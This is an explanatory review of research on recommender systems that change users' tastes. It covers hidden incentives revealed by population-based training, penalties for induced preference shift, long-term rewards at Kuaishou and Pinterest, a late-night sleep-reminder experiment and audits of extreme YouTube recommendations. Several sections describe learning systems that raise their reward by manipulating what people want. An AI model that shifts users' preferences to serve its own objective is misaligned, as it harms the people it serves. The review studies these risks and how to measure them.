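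Suppose a viewer has a 12% chance of clicking on a cookery video and a 10% chance of clicking on a dieting video, and seeing one dieting video raises the chance for later ones to 13%. A system that maximizes the chance of the next click shows cookery. A system that maximizes expected clicks over 11 impressions shows dieting, because dieting yields 0.10 + 10 × 0.13 = 1.40 expected clicks and cookery yields 11 × 0.12 = 1.32. If exposure had no effect on tastes, dieting would yield only 1.10 and both systems would show cookery, so only the long-term system's choice depends on its ability to change the viewer.

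A short-sighted system can still cause drift. If the viewer's chance of clicking on dieting content started at 14%, the system would show it from the beginning, and the viewer's interest would grow as a side effect.

### Hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues consider a recommender whose engineers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks. The recommender can raise its score by making better predictions, which is what the engineers want, or by making its users easier to predict.

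In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if a behaviour would raise the score. It is hidden if the learner wouldn't pick up the behaviour more often than chance, even with unlimited capacity and training, and revealed if it would. A learner may still fail to pursue a revealed incentive, for instance because it can't identify which articles would drive unpredictable readers away.

Rewarding a learner only for its immediate score should hide the incentive to shift its data, because a shift caused now can only improve later scores. Krueger and colleagues don't regard every induced shift as bad. For example, a collision alarm that works well makes its own predictions wrong, because drivers brake in response.

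### The unit test

To check whether a learner really is short-sighted, the researchers built a test so simple that a learner should pursue any incentive revealed to it. An agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, with these rewards:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting earns the agent 0.5 more in the current round, whatever it did in the last one, while cooperating earns it 1 more in the next round. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. An agent passes the test by defecting, even though "cooperating" sounds like the better behavior. For a recommender, defecting would mean showing the item most likely to be clicked, and cooperating would mean giving up clicks now to make the user easier to please later.

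If an agent weights the next round's reward by γ, cooperating changes its total reward by γ − 0.5, so it gains from cooperating only when γ is above 0.5. The researchers set γ to zero, which should make the agent defect every time.

A second version of the test uses predictions instead of moves. The learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best guess for each in any single round is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the first number, the second will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, always guessing zero gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always guessing just over 0.5 for the first number and zero for the second raises the error on the first by about 0.25 but removes the error of 1 on the second, for a total of about 1.25.

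Learners with ordinary training passed both versions almost every time.

### How an outer loop reveals the incentive

Engineers often run a second process on top of training that selects among learners or adjusts their settings. Krueger and colleagues used population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval, it overwrites the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The rewards were the same as before, and each learner still counted only its immediate reward, but with large populations and short intervals, the learners often cooperated.

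An example adapted from the paper's appendix shows how this can happen. Five agents cooperate and each get a reward of 0. One switches to defecting and gets 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over another agent. In the next round the copy gets 0.5, but the original gets −0.5 because it defected last time. A round later both get −0.5 while the three cooperators still get 0, and the outer loop starts replacing the defectors with cooperators. Selection favours agents whose earlier cooperation raised their current reward, even though no agent planned ahead.

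Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action, can fail even without an outer loop. With γ at zero, it failed to learn to defect in 10 of 30 runs. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But when an agent tends to repeat its previous move, the average for defecting moves toward −0.5 and the average for cooperating moves toward 0. These failures occurred only when the agent started with an artificial memory of defecting and its first round followed cooperation. Otherwise, it always learned to defect.

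### A simulated news site

The researchers then simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. When the recommender shows a type of reader an article at the top of the page, that type becomes more interested in similar articles. Readers also become more or less likely to return, depending on how much the top article interests them. The recommender is a small neural network that learns to predict clicks. In each of 20 trials, the researchers ran 20 recommenders with an outer loop that copied the most accurate ones every ten steps, and 20 without the loop.

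With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The mix of readers also changed faster, and usually only one type was left after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, recommenders with the outer loop produced more shift than those without it when accuracy was above 60%, and less when it was below. The researchers suggest that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive.

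Krueger and colleagues emphasise that both kinds of shift are built into this simulation, so the finding is the effect of the outer loop. That effect appeared only when the types of reader started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual tastes. However, no recommender could reach 60% accuracy under the published equations, because they scale each reader type's interests to a fixed length, which limits the chance of a click on any one type of article to about 24%. The code presumably makes readers' choices less random than the equations do.

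### Context swapping

The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves learners between copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's cooperation goes to whichever learner comes next. Cooperators are then much less likely to be favoured by the outer loop. In the unit tests, this reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and one-round intervals, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also prevented all the Q-learning failures.

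The method didn't noticeably reduce the shift on the simulated news site. Krueger and colleagues think it is unsuitable there because the copies of the site diverge, so the best recommendations for one audience are wrong for another. Real groups of users could diverge in the same way.

A platform could try context swapping by moving random groups of users between competing models every day. But swapping everyone would hide a feed's long-term effects from the engineers as well as from the training process. To measure those effects over several months, the platform would need to keep a separate group of users on the same feed throughout.

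### Predicting the shift before launch

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting how a new recommender would change people's tastes before anyone uses it. They start from ordinary logs of what users saw and chose. Preferences don't appear in the logs, so the researchers assume a rule that connects them to choices:

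chance of choosing item *x* ∝ (share of *x* among the items shown) × e^(β · u · x)

Here *u* is the user's current preferences, and β is how consistently the user follows them. A neural network uses a user's history to estimate a probability distribution over their next preferences. The rule turns that estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training adjusts the network until its predictions fit the logged choices.

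To test a new recommender, the researchers have it produce a list, simulate the user's choice from that list, add both to the history and repeat. They average many such runs to forecast how users' tastes would change. Another network estimates a user's initial preferences from their later behaviour. A company could then ask how that user's tastes would have developed under a different recommender from the start.

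The forecast doesn't indicate whether a change is bad. To judge this without defining bad changes, Carroll and colleagues list two "safe shifts" that they trust and treat large departures from them as suspect. One is no change from the user's initial preferences. The other, which they call the natural preference shift, is the change that would occur if the recommender picked items at random.

The departure from a user's safe preferences is the difference between how much the user values the items they chose and how much they would have valued them with the safe preferences. For example, if a dieting video is worth 0.9 to someone now but would have been worth 0.2 at the start, the departure from their initial preferences is 0.7. The penalised recommender maximises the sum of an item's value under current, initial and natural preferences. Unlike Chee's harm penalty, this method doesn't require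 anyone to label harmful items.

### What the penalty did in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they could check. Each user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle, and users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the feed to satisfy. Users follow their preferences more consistently around two points on the circle, so a recommender gains by shifting users' preferences toward those points. The table shows total value over a run for recommenders trained directly on these users, without the learned model.

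| Recommender | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one, but the items its users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed users toward the same point on the circle, though less strongly.

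The penalty kept preferences much closer to both baselines. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but the long-term recommender's engagement fell by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which few companies would accept voluntarily. The penalised system's high sum is unsurprising, since the system was trained to maximise it.

In practice a company would have to train and evaluate the recommender on the learned model of users. The researchers tried this too, using 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each. The learned model correctly scored the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. But it estimated the unpenalised recommender's sum at 7.17, when the true sum was 3.36, and its natural-preference value at +1.48, when the true value was −1.83. For the penalised recommender the estimated sum, 15.15, was close to the true 15.52. The model was least accurate for the recommender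 that changed users most, and made that recommender look safer than it was, probably because few users in the logs had changed that much.

### Is drift without the system a fair baseline?

Carroll and colleagues would ideally compare a user with an imaginary version of the same person who could see the whole catalogue and choose freely. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they use a random feed as an approximation. But a random feed still reflects the catalogue. If creators make a third of their videos about dieting because the old recommender promoted dieting, a third of the random feed will be about dieting. The random feed also moved preferences in the simulation, toward the opposite side of the circle from the other recommenders.

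Even if a company knew how someone's tastes would develop without its system, those tastes might not be good for them. A teenager may be developing an eating disorder because of friends or a sports coach. The penalty would count against a feed that drew the teenager toward other interests, or one that got someone interested in chemistry, because both would depart from the natural shift.

Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes, and defend it as a cautious choice when nobody can say which changes are good. This defence is good when safe shifts are used as an alarm, because a person can check each departure and decide whether it matters. It is weaker when the penalty is part of training, because the recommender then avoids good departures as well as bad ones. Krueger and colleagues prefer in many cases to remove the incentive to change people's preferences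 without adding an incentive to preserve them, because people can change their minds for good reasons, such as hearing a sound argument.

It is also unclear whether anyone could estimate the baseline for real people. In the choice rule, β and *u* affect behaviour only through their product, so a user with strong preferences who follows them loosely makes the same choices as one with weak preferences who follows them closely. The simulation avoids this problem because preferences there have a direction but no strength. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that different preferences can produce identical choices. Their estimates held up when they assumed a somewhat wrong choice rule, but they could check this only because they knew the true preferences.

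Estimating natural drift also requires data on people who use a random feed for a long time. Kuaishou mixed its random videos into an ordinary feed, and people watched only 13% of each on average. Many would presumably leave a feed of random videos alone. The simulated users can't leave, because they must choose something from every list.

A company could instead give a hold-out group a simple feed, such as posts from followed accounts in date order, and compare that group's tastes with those of other users. It could measure this baseline without a theory of preferences. The comparison would show how far the recommender had changed users' tastes relative to the simple feed, but people would still have to decide whether the difference was acceptable.

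### Long-term objectives in production

Companies were training recommenders on longer-term outcomes before 2025. In 2019, YouTube reported a recommender that used reinforcement learning, meaning it learned from the rewards that followed its choices. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it was one of several systems that nominated videos for a separate model to rank, and YouTube judged it on the time people spent watching.

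Most of the 2025 and 2026 reports covered here come from Kuaishou and Pinterest. The Kuaishou reports are *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), *OneMall* and *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025). The Pinterest reports are *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) and *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026). *RecoMind* (2025) describes a test on a video streaming platform.

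| Source | What earns a reward | Reported use |
|---|---|---|
| *OneRec Technical Report* | A model's preference score for each video | Continuous training on Kuaishou's live data |
| *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* | Adds feedback from real users to model scores | Live tests; time in app up 0.467% on Kuaishou and 0.741% on Kuaishou Lite |
| *OneMall* | The ranking model's score | Deployed in Kuaishou's shopping service |
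| *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* | The lifelong value of a viewer's relationship with a creator | Tests on 20% of users in 2024; weekly retention up 0.021% |
| *RecoMind* | Feedback over a whole session | Live test; videos watched up 8.85% |
| *Save, Revisit, Retain* | Returning to saved posts within a day or a week | Two-month live test in 2025, about 12 million users per group |
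| Wang and colleagues | Later saves, downloads and screenshots; engagement with new interests | Deployed in Pinterest's home feed, related posts, search and notifications |

Companies choose what to publish, so a platform that doesn't appear in the table may still use such methods.

A recommender system can use reinforcement learning without optimising for long-term outcomes, or the other way round. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) points out that OneRec uses reinforcement learning to match another model's scores, not to increase long-term reward. Pinterest uses ordinary supervised predictions to improve retention. Whether a system can gain by changing its users depends on what its reward counts, so an auditor who checked only for reinforcement learning would miss Pinterest.

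Wang and colleagues found that saving posts and following a chain of related posts within a session predict whether people will come back. Pinterest calls such a chain a "rabbit hole", whether or not its content becomes narrower or more extreme. The new reward for a recommendation adds up the saves, downloads and screenshots that follow it in the session, with more weight on those that come sooner. In a live test, it increased the number of weekly users by about 0.1%.

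Another of Pinterest's rewards directly encourages people to engage with something new. If a user engages with a post unlike any of their established interests, that example counts double in training. The share of weekly users who engaged with two or more types of interest rose by 0.18%. Many users may welcome the wider range, but Carroll's penalty for departing from initial preferences would count against it. The experiment also doesn't distinguish users who developed a new interest from those who already had one that Pinterest hadn't detected.

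### Has any recommender learned to do this?

None of these production reports shows that a recommender learned to change people's tastes because doing so raised its reward. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. They also acknowledge that they designed their simulation so that changing preferences would raise the recommender's reward, which may not happen on every real platform. Krueger and colleagues don't claim that hidden incentives are the main cause of filter bubbles or fake news.

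The usual argument is that long-term optimisation creates the incentive to change users, even if nobody intends it. In the cookery example, any method that is good enough at maximising clicks over 11 impressions will show the dieting video. This argument is sound, but it only shows that the incentive exists. A system will act on it only if the reward covers enough time for tastes to change and the effect is large enough to learn from the data.

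Many of the rewards in use probably cover too short a period to capture slow changes in taste. Matveev's music recommender, which the researchers tested only offline, multiplies a reward by 0.9 for each track further ahead, so a like 50 tracks later counts about 0.5% as much as an immediate one. Such a system might learn to exploit a passing mood, but it would gain almost nothing from an interest that took months to develop. Kuaishou's lifelong reward covers a much longer period, so it is a better place to look for the effect.

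Selecting among models could also reveal the incentive to change users, even if each model optimizes only for short-term results. Pinterest tests new versions of its home feed for three to four weeks, and uses an automatic search outside the ranking model to set the weights in its scoring formula. Wang and colleagues choose weights that improve retention without reducing immediate engagement. These practices resemble population-based training because they select whole recommenders partly by how their users behave weeks later. The selection pressure is presumably much weaker, since a company tests far fewer versions, and small populations failed Krueger's test less often.

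Selecting algorithms by their long-term effects on users can also protect those users. Pinterest at first penalised posts that people opened and left within a second. Overall home feed results improved, and Pinterest would have kept this penalty if it hadn't tracked users for longer. The longer measurement showed that less regular users were becoming less engaged and less likely to return. The team then used a half-second limit for those users, and the decline didn't recur in a month-long test.

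A platform could look for the effect when it next tests a long-term reward. After the test, it would return both groups to the same feed and insert a few random videos, as in the cookery experiment proposed earlier. If the groups responded differently, the new reward had changed people's tastes. To find out whether the system gained from changing those tastes, engineers could retrain it on simulated users whose tastes never change. If it then stopped recommending the items that had shifted real users' tastes, those recommendations had probably depended on the shift.

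## A sleep reminder that retrained a short-video recommender

When a platform tests a safety feature, it usually measures how people respond, but the recommender also learns from those responses and may then change what it shows. In a June 2026 preprint, *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang argue that this happened at one of China's largest short-video platforms. The platform promoted videos telling people to go to sleep, and the group that received more of them used the app more at night for at least two months.

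### The campaign

The platform has over 400 million daily users. A typical feed contains about 400 videos a day, and the user watches around 120 of them for five seconds or more. For the campaign, 28 celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, each recorded clips, generally under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep.

The experiment ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to a treatment group and the rest to a control group. Between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the recommender scored reminder clips for treated users as

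score = f(user, video, context) + b

where *f* is the ordinary score and *b* is a fixed bonus that the platform didn't disclose. Once a reminder had appeared in someone's feed, the system dropped the bonus for that person, so each treated user received at most one boosted clip. Control users could still get a reminder if it ranked high enough without the bonus.

Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users from each group, who had all used the app on the first day. In the treated group, 18.5% of users received at least one reminder, compared with 2.3% in the control group.

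### More late-night viewing

During the campaign, treated users spent 14.75% more time on the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. than control users, and 2.18% more time on it overall. For someone who uses the app for the typical 1.8 hours a day, the overall increase is about two minutes.

These figures come from an analysis of 1.6 million user-days. Its standard errors appear to treat eight days from one person as eight independent observations. A second analysis uses one observation per user per week, so its uncertainty estimates are more believable. The table shows results from the second analysis, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

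| Week | Late-night use | Total app use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign week | +13.8% (12.0 to 15.6) | +2.1% (1.2 to 2.9) |
| 1 week after | +6.9% (5.1 to 8.8) | +0.9% (0.0 to 1.7) |
| 5 weeks after | +4.4% (2.6 to 6.2) | +0.9% (0.0 to 1.9) |
| 8 weeks after | +3.6% (1.8 to 5.4) | +0.4% (−0.6 to 1.3) |

The rise in late-night use is clear in every week and had not ended when the measurements stopped. The evidence for a lasting rise in total use is much weaker.

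Most treated users never saw a reminder, so Luo and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who saw one because of the bonus. They estimated a 93% increase in late-night use. But that percentage is relative to the average for all users, including the roughly one-third who never opened the app at night during the experiment. Excluding them from the average lowers the figure to about 60%. The people who saw reminders probably used the app at night more than most, which would lower it further.

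### Forced exploration

Luo and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to what the recommender learned. Suppose the system underestimates someone's interest in celebrity videos. It rarely shows them any, so it gets little evidence that it is wrong. When the campaign makes it show a celebrity clip and the person watches, the system gets evidence it would not otherwise have collected, and it recommends more such videos even after the bonus ends. Luo and colleagues call this forced exploration. Random insertions like Kuaishou's also force exploration, but spread it over many topics.

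In their mathematical model, the system's estimate of a user's interest changes according to

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true interest

where ω, between 0 and 1, is larger when the new evidence is more informative. The system changes the feed only if the estimate moves by more than some threshold. For example, suppose the old estimate is 0.10, the true interest is 0.30 and the threshold is 0.05. Ordinary viewing, with ω at 0.1, moves the estimate to 0.12, so the feed stays the same. The campaign, with ω at 0.5, moves it to 0.20, so the feed changes and suits the person better.

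The model covers only one round of learning. In reality, small amounts of ordinary evidence would presumably add up until the system corrected its estimate for control users too. The difference between the groups would then shrink, as it did over the eight weeks.

It is harder to explain how so little exploration could have such a large effect. Luo and colleagues note that the bonus altered at most one in 400 of a treated user's daily recommendations. Over the whole campaign, the share was at most one in about 3,200. One clip could start a feedback loop by leading to related videos that the person also watches. The system could also have learned from the pooled responses of many treated users, but then it would probably have changed the control group's feeds too.

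### Did the feed change, or the users?

The reminders might also have changed people directly, for instance by making them like celebrities or the app more. The extra viewing could therefore come from an induced covariate shift (a change in what people saw) or an induced concept shift (a change in how they responded).

In the eight weeks after the campaign, gaming videos' share of recommendations was 3.9% higher, in relative terms, in the treatment group than in the control group, and the share of videos about books was 2.4% lower. Celebrity videos gained only 0.6%, less than would be expected if the system had discovered a demand for celebrities. Luo and colleagues explain the pattern by how closely each category is related to celebrity content. Categories that had been common in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment tended to gain the most.

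Part of this may have a simpler explanation. If people watch more gaming videos at night than during the day, extra late-night viewing would raise the gaming share even if the algorithm stayed the same. Comparing the two groups' feeds at the same hour would help separate these explanations.

People also played a larger share of the videos they were offered in almost every category. If the clips had worked as advertisements for celebrity content, this share should have risen most in related categories. Luo and colleagues found no significant relationship between how related a category was and the change in this share (p = 0.23), but found a strong one for recommendations (p < 0.001). They conclude that the system had become better at choosing videos within each category. However, finding that only one relationship is significant doesn't establish that the two differ. These data also don't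 distinguish better choices from a greater willingness to watch.

Luo and colleagues also looked for effects where there should be none. Treated users who never opened the app at night during the campaign used it no more than similar control users. Live-stream viewing, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change significantly either, and they take this as evidence that users didn't become more attached to the platform. But in the weekly analysis, the interval for live-stream viewing, about −2% to +3%, rules out a rise as large as the one in late-night use but not one as large as the 2.1% rise in total use.

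Luo and colleagues also expected the feed to change most for people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system would have the most left to learn about them. They divided users into five groups by earlier exposure, from highest to lowest. Celebrity content's share of recommendations changed by −0.05%, 1.13%, 1.71%, 0.62% and 0.62%, respectively. The change was largest in the middle group, as expected, but none of the differences from the first group is statistically significant.

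Habit is probably the strongest rival explanation. Someone who stays up until three watching videos may find it easier to do so again the next night. Luo and colleagues argue that habit would repeat old viewing patterns, not change the mix of categories. But a habit of watching later could change the mix if people watch different things at night. The randomised comparison is good evidence that the campaign raised late-night use and changed what people were offered, but it is much less clear how much of the increase came from the recommender's learning.

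### When the control group learns too

The experiment measured late-night use while the recommender continued to learn. Judging the campaign by how many people it reached would have made it look successful, because treated users were about eight times as likely to get a reminder. Simulating it with a fixed recommender would have missed any learning. However, treated and control users shared parts of one model, so their behaviour could affect each other's recommendations.

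Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error symbiosis bias. They found signs of it on a large commercial recommender, in a test that promoted recently published content in some countries but not others. In the control countries, engagement with recent content was higher where people's tastes overlapped more with those in treated countries. They acknowledge that this is a correlation, but it is what one would expect if data from treated countries had changed recommendations elsewhere.

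An invented example shows what this does to a measured effect. Suppose late-night use averages 10 minutes a day without a campaign. The campaign adds one minute for each treated user through that user's own history. It also changes the shared model in a way that would add two minutes for everyone if all users were treated, and proportionally less if fewer were.

| Share of users treated | Treated users | Control users | Measured effect |
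|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.2 minutes | 10.2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 50% | 12 minutes | 11 minutes | 1 minute |
| 100% | 13 minutes | None | Not measurable |

Launching the campaign for everyone would add three minutes, but the experiment measures a gain of one minute at either size. This is because the shared learning raises both groups equally, so it does not affect the difference between them.

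Luo and colleagues expect little contamination in the sleep experiment because only 10% of users were treated, the bonus changed few recommendations, the platform updated its models in batches, and each user's profile depends mainly on that user's own history. These are good reasons to think the control group behaved almost normally. But as the first row of the table shows, a platform can't infer from this what would happen after a full launch. Zheng and Zhao (2025) warn in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* that the effect in a small treatment group can differ substantially from the effect of full deployment.

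Luo and colleagues call their estimates conservative lower bounds, because shared learning should push control users in the same direction as treated ones. This is plausible here, but shared learning doesn't lead to underestimates in every experiment. In Brennan's model of tests that compare two algorithms, sharing data can make the new algorithm look better or worse than it is, depending on which algorithm produces more useful data.

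### What it costs to separate the groups

A platform could train a separate model on each group's data, but each model would then have less data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that this is a particular problem when the treatment group is small. With a 10/90 split, the control model would have nine times as much data, and the resulting difference in accuracy could look like an effect of the campaign. To avoid this, Brennan and colleagues describe a design that compares two equal groups and leaves out everyone else.

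A stricter design also divides the videos, so that treated users see only videos from treated creators. Su and colleagues used a version of it to measure how exploration changes the range of videos that attract viewers. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran this design at Snap with no treatment, to measure the effect of the isolation itself. With 10% of viewers in a group, cutting that group's share of creators from 70% to 10% reduced the time people spent on unfamiliar content by 12.3%. In a group with only 2% of viewers and creators, the loss was 29.8%. The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large. A platform that compared such a group with ordinary users could easily mistake the effect of isolation for an effect of its new feature.

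Assigning whole countries or communities to one group keeps most of the shared learning within that group without taking data away from the models, but the estimates become less precise and some influence still passes between groups. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) tested a compromise in advertising between sharing all the data and sharing none. It trained the new model on the old model's data, but removed cases where the two would have chosen very different ads or the old model would have bid much more. In a live test, this kept business results closer to those of an uncontaminated model than either extreme did. The best settings varied, so a video platform would have to find its own.

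Even a long-running hold-out group, such as the TikTok one described in a later section, provides a clean comparison only if data from other users don't change its recommendations.

### A sharper test of the reminder

A platform could freeze some users' profiles to test whether late-night use rose because of what the recommender learned or because the reminder changed users directly. It would randomly choose half of each group and keep the recommender's record of their interests as it was before the campaign. If late-night use rose only among treated users whose profiles could change, the recommender's learning would be responsible. If it rose equally in both halves of the treated group, the reminder would have changed people directly. The Yandex results described earlier suggest that freezing profiles for a few days reduces accuracy only slightly, though an eight-week freeze might reduce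 it much more.

The test would also need a group that received celebrity clips with no message about sleep. Without one, Luo and colleagues can't tell whether the reminder itself kept people up or any short celebrity clip would have done the same. Weak evidence suggests the message worked for some people. Among those who hadn't used the app at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but the difference was only marginally significant.

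The experiment covers one campaign on one platform, and Luo and colleagues leave open whether other interventions, such as demoting harmful content, would have similar effects. They inferred what the recommender had learned from changes in people's feeds and reported no measurements of the user profiles. They also did not measure sleep. *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* links adopting TikTok to later bedtimes and moderately less sleep among heavy users, but not among light ones. The extra late-night viewing may therefore have reduced some people's sleep, while others might otherwise have spent those hours awake on another app.

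## Studies of extreme and harmful recommendations on YouTube

The platform in the sleep experiment could change the feed for a random tenth of its users. Researchers outside YouTube can't do that, and they have argued for years about whether its recommendations lead people toward extreme political videos. Most of their evidence comes from comments, browsing records and simulated accounts. Campaigners have separately tested whether YouTube recommends starvation videos to teenage girls, and their results have been much less favorable to the company than the research on political videos.

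### Comments, browsing records and simulated accounts

Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2020), in *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, used comments to follow people from one channel to another. They collected over 72 million comments on about 330,000 videos from 349 channels, and sorted the channels into mainstream media and three political communities, of which the alt-right was the most extreme. Many people who commented on alt-right videos had earlier commented only on the milder channels. The comments show this migration, but not whether people reached the videos through recommendations or other routes, such as a friend's link.

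*Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2021) used browsing records from more than 300,000 Americans between 2016 and 2019, which include people who never comment. On average, their viewing did not become more radical over the months or during a single session, as would be expected if recommendations pulled people toward extremes. People who watched radical videos also tended to visit similar sites elsewhere on the web, which suggests that they were already interested in such content when they came to YouTube.

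In *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) linked the browsing records of 1,181 Americans to their survey answers. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a few people who had already expressed strong gender and racial resentment. These people often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites, while non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for these channels. The survey measured resentment before the researchers recorded the browsing, but participants had presumably used YouTube for years by then, so earlier viewing may have contributed to their resentment.

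In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation System for Ideologically Congenial, Extreme, and Problematic Recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) created 100,000 simulated accounts that each watched videos of one political leaning and then followed the recommendations. The share of recommendations from problematic channels, such as conspiracy and alt-right channels, grew as the accounts followed more recommendations, especially for very right-wing accounts. The share never exceeded 2.5%, but over a third of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

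These results are compatible, because an account that follows every recommendation can encounter a few extreme videos even if most real people never watch any. Neither method shows what a given person would have watched without recommendations. If a far-right viewer would have found even more extreme videos on their own, a slanted feed might still make that person's viewing milder.

### Counterfactual bots

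*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) uses bots, which are programs that operate logged-in YouTube accounts. Each experiment starts from 120 videos that one person watched in sequence. These sequences come from the desktop browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022.

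Four bots watch the first 60 of these videos, so YouTube has the same evidence about all of them. They then diverge for another 60 videos:

| Bot | What it watches next |
|---|---|
| Control | The videos the real person watched next |
| Up next | The top video in the sidebar |
| Random sidebar | Any of the top 30 sidebar videos |
| Random homepage | Any of the top 15 homepage videos |

The researchers gave each video the political score of its channel. The average score is zero, and positive scores indicate a right-leaning channel. Videos scoring above 0.16, two standard deviations above the average, count as far right. Histories dominated by far-right videos made up only about 1% of those that included any news, so the researchers oversampled them, choosing 93 far-right histories and 32 centrist ones. They aimed to run each experiment three times because YouTube can recommend different videos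 to accounts with identical histories.

For centrist histories, all four bots ended up watching similar videos. For far-right histories, the three bots that followed recommendations watched more moderate videos than the control bot, and the gap was widest for the people who had watched the most far-right content. The gap didn't change much as the bots kept watching. A further experiment with far-left histories gave similar results.

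Hosseinmardi and colleagues also summarise the gap with a regression, which gives 0.029 for the up-next bot, 0.016 for the random sidebar and 0.047 for the random homepage. As the equation is printed, these are predicted gaps for someone who watched no centrist, right-wing or far-right videos in the first phase, not average gaps. The comparison between groups of users is better evidence.

That comparison also avoids a common error. The researchers classified people only by their first 60 videos. People selected for an unusually extreme stretch of viewing will probably watch slightly less extreme videos afterwards, which would make the control bot look more moderate and narrow the gap, but the gap still appeared.

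People who had just watched two to four far-right videos in quick succession tended to keep watching partisan videos, but their recommendations shifted less in that direction than their viewing did. The researchers conclude that such a burst reflects a change in the person's interests and doesn't cause the algorithm to recommend more extreme content.

### How long an old interest lasts

In a second experiment, bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from the histories of 44 heavy viewers of far-right content, then switched to the viewing history of a centrist. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 centrist videos, regardless of the length of the earlier history. They declined more slowly on the homepage, where a few still appeared after 90 centrist videos, and a longer far-right history delayed the decline.

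Someone who watches five videos a day would take six days to watch 30 videos and 18 days to watch 90. During that time, they would have to keep ignoring the old recommendations. The bots always did this because they followed a script, but a real person who clicked on one would give the system new evidence of the old interest. The experiment therefore measures how fast the feed adapts to someone who has already lost interest in a topic. The feed could take much longer to adapt to someone who is struggling to give up the topic.

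### What counts as the user's own preference

The bots that followed recommendations picked the top video or chose at random, whereas real viewers choose what interests them. Suppose a sidebar has 30 videos and six are far right. A bot choosing at random watches a far-right video 20% of the time, and a fan who always picks one of the six does so 100% of the time. Under the paper's method, the difference of 80 percentage points counts as the fan's preference and the recommender counts as having a moderating effect, even though every far-right video the fan watched came from the sidebar.

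If YouTube removed the six videos, the fan might search for others or watch something else. The bot results can't show which, because none of the bots represents the same fan choosing from a different sidebar. They show only that people in the sample would not have ended up watching more extreme videos if they had stopped choosing and followed YouTube's suggestions.

The real histories are also subject to the algorithmic confounding described in the first section, because YouTube's earlier recommendations may have shaped these people's interests. The experiment provides good evidence about how the recommender responds to established interests, but little evidence about how those interests formed.

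The experiments also have practical limits. The bots compressed several months of viewing into two or three days, and the histories exclude viewing on phones. More importantly, the experiments ran in early 2023, after YouTube had made major changes to its algorithm in 2019. YouTube claimed that these changes reduced viewing of borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50% to 70%. Nobody outside the company can run the old system, so the bots can't show whether earlier claims of radicalisation were right at the time.

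### A replica of YouTube with slanted recommendations

Testing whether similar people choose differently when shown different recommendations requires real participants and control over the recommendations. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran four such experiments for *Short-Term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*. They built a site that resembled YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control and the minimum wage, and randomly assigned nearly 9,000 participants to balanced or slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had little effect on participants' opinions about policy.

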